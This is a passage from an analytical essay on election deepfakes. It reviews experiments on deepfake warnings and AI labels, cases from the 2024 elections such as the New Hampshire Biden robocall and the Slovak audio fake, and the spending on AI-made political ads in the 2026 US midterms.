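The warning thus removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Disbelief in the warning does not fully explain the rest. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still used its content to conclude that the official was guilty. A third experiment, with a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat, had a similar result. Without a warning, 87.5 percent of viewers believed the fake confession, compared with 56 percent with one.

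A serious objection to applying this result to voters is that participants judged a fictional official from a fake video in a made-up story. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot and considered him guilty within the story without believing the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out explanations of this kind. The groups were also small. And voters usually know something about a candidate beforehand, which could make a flagged fake easier to dismiss, or easier to accept if they already dislike the person.

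*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, that still used a fictional case. Everyone read a briefing on a hit-and-run, and all but a control group then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was likely to be false clearly reduced belief in the politician's guilt. Setting aside the other factors tested, the warning accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in guilt scores in the first experiment and 6 percent in the second. But people who had read the warning still thought the politician guiltier than the control group did. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions, but even combined with the warning, this only halved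 the video's effect.

The warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video began. A small tag under a post, or YouTube's label in the video description, would probably have less effect.

### What labels do to everything else in the feed

Labels can also reduce belief in true claims. *Labeling AI-generated media online* covered only misleading images, so it couldn't show whether labels harm true posts. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, included true claims illustrated with AI images. Labels made people less willing to believe and share those posts too. A campaign that illustrates an accurate statement about taxes with an AI picture therefore has a reason not to disclose that the picture is AI-generated.

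A mistaken label on a genuine recording is worse. When Clark and Lewandowsky put their deepfake warning on the real bribery video, 66 percent of viewers judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 90 percent of those who saw it without the warning. In the influencer experiment, the share fell from 83 to 79 percent, so the size of the damage is uncertain. The 2024 video detectors flagged many genuine clips, so a platform that used their results to label videos automatically would often make this mistake.

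Labels also affect how viewers judge images without them. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI images, and asked whether the events had happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had labels. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labeled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabeled images by about a fifth as much. The participants were young and only 3 percent placed themselves on the political right, but the larger American experiments found the same tendency. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) also found that labeling AI images made false claims more credible when the claims appeared with human-made images. The same effect would make a false caption on a real photograph more credible.

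A rough estimate from the German figures is that labeling does more good than harm when a platform labels more than one in six AI fakes. If *p* is the share labeled, the average change in the fakes' perceived authenticity is −0.27*p* + 0.054(1 − *p*), which is zero at one in six. In March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest were far above that share, TikTok was at about twice that share, and Instagram was slightly below it, with labels on 15 of 105 images. The true threshold is probably lower, because people may read less into a missing label when labels are rare, and because some of the added trust correctly goes to genuine photographs.

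## What the 2024 elections and the 2026 midterms showed

Without figures from the accord's signatories, most of what is known about the 2024 election fakes comes from outsiders who collected the ones people noticed.

### Counting the deepfakes of 2024

For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's tracker of AI use in elections around the world. They saw no intent to deceive in 39 of them. These included parodies, speeches that a candidate had openly translated with AI, and chatbots' wrong answers to honest questions, which are not deepfakes. A Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read to voters. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams that used a politician's face, and 35 were attempts at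 political deception.

For every deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make similar content without AI by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the tracker turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. The estimates are rough, and AI changes more than the price. For example, it lets a forger fake a voice without an accomplice who might later talk to a reporter.

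A sample of 70 deepfakes from the US presidential race shows a similar pattern. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) drew the sample from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database at Purdue University and sorted the items by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered their subject. Only 11.6 percent, about eight items, were both realistic and hostile. Another 10.1 percent were realistic and flattering. The remaining 78.3 percent were plainly unreal, including several that used P'Nut, a pet squirrel that animal control had euthanized, to support Donald Trump. Because a detector does not measure whether viewers believe an image, even a perfect one would mostly have flagged pictures in this sample that fooled no one.

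Both collections include only fakes that somebody noticed and reported, so they omit any clip that fooled everyone and probably any that circulated only in private chats. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that entries may be missing but point out that a separate worldwide list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had only 133 entries. Missing entries are a bigger concern for phone calls and private messages than for clips with millions of views, which attract fact-checkers. The counts also give a parody that hardly anyone saw the same weight as a robocall to thousands of voters.

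Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for AI research, identified AI interference in 19 of more than 100 national elections held since 2023, GovTech reported, but saw no clear sign that the results differed from what polls had suggested. Polls often miss by several points, so this comparison could reveal only a large effect.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that small effects should be expected because persuading voters of anything is hard, with or without AI. It cites a pooled analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. But findings about ordinary ads may not apply to a fabricated confession, and even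 a tiny average effect could change the result of a race decided by a few hundred votes. A message giving the wrong polling day can also reduce a candidate's vote without changing anyone's political opinions.

### The New Hampshire robocall and the Slovak recording

The New Hampshire robocall was an attempt of that last kind. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had been working for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, paid New Orleans magician Paul Carpenter $150 to clone Biden's voice. Carpenter told NBC News that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. The calls went out on 21 January 2024, two days before the primary, and the caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

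The calls carried no audible label identifying the voice as AI-generated. Recipients complained, and by Monday NBC News had reported the calls and the state attorney general had announced an investigation. Recipients and reporters thus exposed the calls before the polls opened. Detection software helped later, when Pindrop, a detection company, concluded within days of the vote that the voice had been made with ElevenLabs' software, and ElevenLabs suspended the account behind it. The state used phone records to trace the companies that had carried the calls, and reporters identified Kramer from what Carpenter told them.

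The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned AI-generated voices in robocalls soon afterwards (Tuquero, 2024, *'Not the AI election'*) and later fined Kramer $6 million. At his criminal trial, Kramer's lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of every charge of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI made much difference here, because a human impressionist could have recorded the same fixed message, and Kramer's $150 fee suggests they are right about the cost.

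The Slovak case is more troubling. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes. Both immediately said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the AFP news agency found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovakia's legally required quiet period before voting made the recording hard to rebut in the media, and Meta's rule against manipulated media at the time covered video but not audio. Šimečka's party came second to Robert Fico's Smer.

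Many commentators later described this as the first election that a deepfake had swung. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that the evidence doesn't support this and that the story draws attention away from Slovaks' low trust in institutions and the pro-Russian disinformation they already faced. Nobody can rule out that the deepfake had a smaller effect.

The tools of 2024 would probably have added little. The recording's lack of a credential would not have marked it as fake, because most genuine recordings lacked one too. A watermark would have helped only if the forger had used a generator that added one. Šimečka could not have signed anything to prove that a conversation never took place. A good audio detector might have given fact-checkers an answer a few hours sooner, which could have helped with two days left if Facebook had then acted on it.

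### A real crowd that Trump called fake

In August 2024, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her arrival at an airport near Detroit. Thousands of people were actually there, and journalists had taken their own pictures (Atlantic Council, 2024). Supporters of the claim pointed out that the side of Harris's plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it.

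This is a weak form of the liar's dividend, because so many witnesses could contradict the claim. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, ran the photograph through detectors and found no evidence of AI. His result was useful confirmation but hardly decisive. The tools would matter more for a recording with a single source, such as one made on a waiter's phone at a private dinner, if the phone had cryptographically signed it.

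How much politicians gain by calling real evidence fake is uncertain. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested such denials on more than 15,000 Americans. Falsely calling a scandal misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched it on video. However, the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when people had less reason to doubt a video. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, now thinks the main harm from AI-made media is that bad actors can dismiss real material as fake, according to *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026).

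### Why 2024 was quiet

If detectors and watermarks were the reason deepfakes caused little disruption in the year's elections, there should be evidence of convincing fakes that platforms caught or labeled. No such evidence has come to light, though platforms might have unpublished records. The tools could also have deterred forgers who expected to be exposed.

The best evidence suggests that something other than detection or watermarking held people back. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed political consultants, influencers and advertisers in India, along with fact-checkers and officials there and in Taiwan. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risk. They wanted to persuade people and saw little need to fool them. Creators have an interest in describing themselves this way, and an anonymous foreign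 operative has no reputation to protect. Still, their account fits the American sample, in which nearly four-fifths of the items were openly unreal. The interviews also showed that AI could help propagandists get past detection systems.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, gives AI companies more credit for the quiet. He points to their rules against political misuse and their monitoring of users, and there is evidence to support him. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Biden and their running mates in the month before the 2024 election. Monitoring has also caught misuse. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian operation that had tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories through seven invented reporters, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*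 (Ahmed, 2026). That operation used text, but companies can watch for the same pattern of behavior in accounts that make pictures.

The 250,000 figure counts requests, so one user could account for dozens, and many people may have wanted only a joke. It doesn't measure how many people then went to another generator, such as Grok, the chatbot on X, which readily made pictures of the candidates from August 2024. Refusals probably stopped some casual fakes. But the safeguards Frazier credits act before a file exists or on the account that makes it, so they don't depend on detectors or watermarks. Even if his argument is entirely right, it doesn't support the claim that those tools would neutralize election deepfakes.

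Kapoor and Narayanan think safeguards had little to stop, because people who wanted to mislead voters already had cheaper methods. The News Literacy Project, an education non-profit, found that fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI-made ones in its collection of 2024 election misinformation. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. A watermark decoder would find nothing in the clip of a Harris speech that somebody slowed down until she seemed to slur her words. It would also find nothing in a clip from India of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, who appeared to predict his opponent's victory after an editor cut the word "not".

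Kapoor and Narayanan also make an argument about demand. Misinformation succeeds mainly with people who already agree with its message, and they don't need it to be very realistic. Additional fakes then compete for the attention of the same partisans. This argument explains 2024 well where two hostile camps already had all the misinformation they wanted, and Kapoor and Narayanan think it fits that setting best. It explains less about a fake like the robocall, whose targets had no prior wish to believe it.

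Oren Etzioni, who founded TrueMedia.org, offered a less reassuring explanation, that AI video was not yet good enough. If so, election deepfakes would become a bigger problem when the generators improved.

The Brennan Center objects to the usual framing of the question because a deepfake can do harm without measurably changing a result. A voter who stayed home because of the robocall lost a vote even though Biden won the primary comfortably, and Tódová had to defend her reputation regardless of how Šimečka's party did. The objection is sound, and it limits what the lack of a measurable effect on the 2024 results can prove. It doesn't strengthen the case for detection and watermarking, which did little to prevent these harms either.

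### The midterms of 2026

By 2026 the generators were far better, and American campaigns were using them. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in 2024. By 11 October 2026 it had identified 220 such ads, backed by more than $137 million in spending (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The total after the vote was $187 million, and 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

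These sums cover more than deepfakes, because an ad counts even if AI only supplied a stock shot of a handshake. The researchers found their cases by following news reports, searching for ads with AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals, and the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes the resulting totals as an undercount.

Disclaimers became less common as the number of ads grew. In late May, 48 percent of the first 33 ads had a disclaimer, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. By October, the share of all 220 ads with one was below 30 percent. The true share is probably lower, because ads with disclaimers were easier to find.

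State law was part of the reason. Solender (2026) reported in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* that four states prohibited certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 more required disclosure, but no federal law dealt with them. In Georgia, where the law required no disclosure, a Republican group ran unlabeled ads that showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. New York did require disclosure, but Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, released a video that showed an AI-made Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani strolling through a park and never mentioned AI. Goldin (2026) reported in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that state Democrats had filed a complaint about his AI ads in August. Blakeman defended the ads as satire.

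Platforms did not label deepfakes reliably. Before the Texas primary, The Texas Tribune (2026) found YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" notice on a parody that showed Trump as a baby. A more sophisticated fake of Representative Wesley Hunt as a show dog, posted by Senator John Cornyn, had no disclosure. Colorado and Washington go further than most states by requiring a label in the file's metadata as well as on screen, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The metadata could help a platform label an ad automatically, but it does not help someone watching the ad on television.

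But the tools of 2024 were not designed for most of these ads, because their sponsors were known and several disclosed the AI themselves. In Michigan, a group called Front Line Action showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a "Death to America" card, and stated both aloud and in writing that it had used AI. In Pennsylvania, an AI version of Governor Josh Shapiro told viewers that AI had made the ad. Viewers of these two ads would have learned nothing new from a detector. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, warned that voters who recognize an ad as AI may still absorb the misinformation in it. The same thing happened to many of the people who saw warnings in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments.

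Two ads in the Texas Senate race show how hard it had become to separate real statements from fabricated ones. Ken Paxton's campaign ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, delivered a monologue on God and gender. Walker found that the monologue drew on Talarico's real remarks but altered some of the wording and dropped some of the context. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an ad from a conservative non-profit, viewed millions of times, that showed an AI-generated Talarico in a dress, singing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". The label "AI-generated" is accurate for both ads, but viewers cannot learn from it which of the words Talarico had actually said.

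Talarico and many other Democrats won. NPR, the US public radio network, headlined its report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads. The outcome is what one would expect from Simon and Altay's argument, but it is weak evidence about the ads themselves. Talarico might have won by more without them, and a national swing against the party that bought most of them would hide a modest effect in any single race.

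The midterms only partly support Etzioni's explanation. Spending rose more than 3,000-fold as the generators improved, but better technology may not be the whole reason. Ridout told Rogelberg that AI video had been around for a couple of years, but campaigns were slow to adopt it because they worried about ethics and about how their own parties' voters would react. The surge also consisted mainly of signed attack ads, and the Wesleyan researchers were not counting the hidden, last-minute forgeries that people feared in 2024. Anonymous fakes remained easy to produce. Ahmed reports that popular chatbots were still making election deepfakes when the Brennan Center tested them in the months before the vote.
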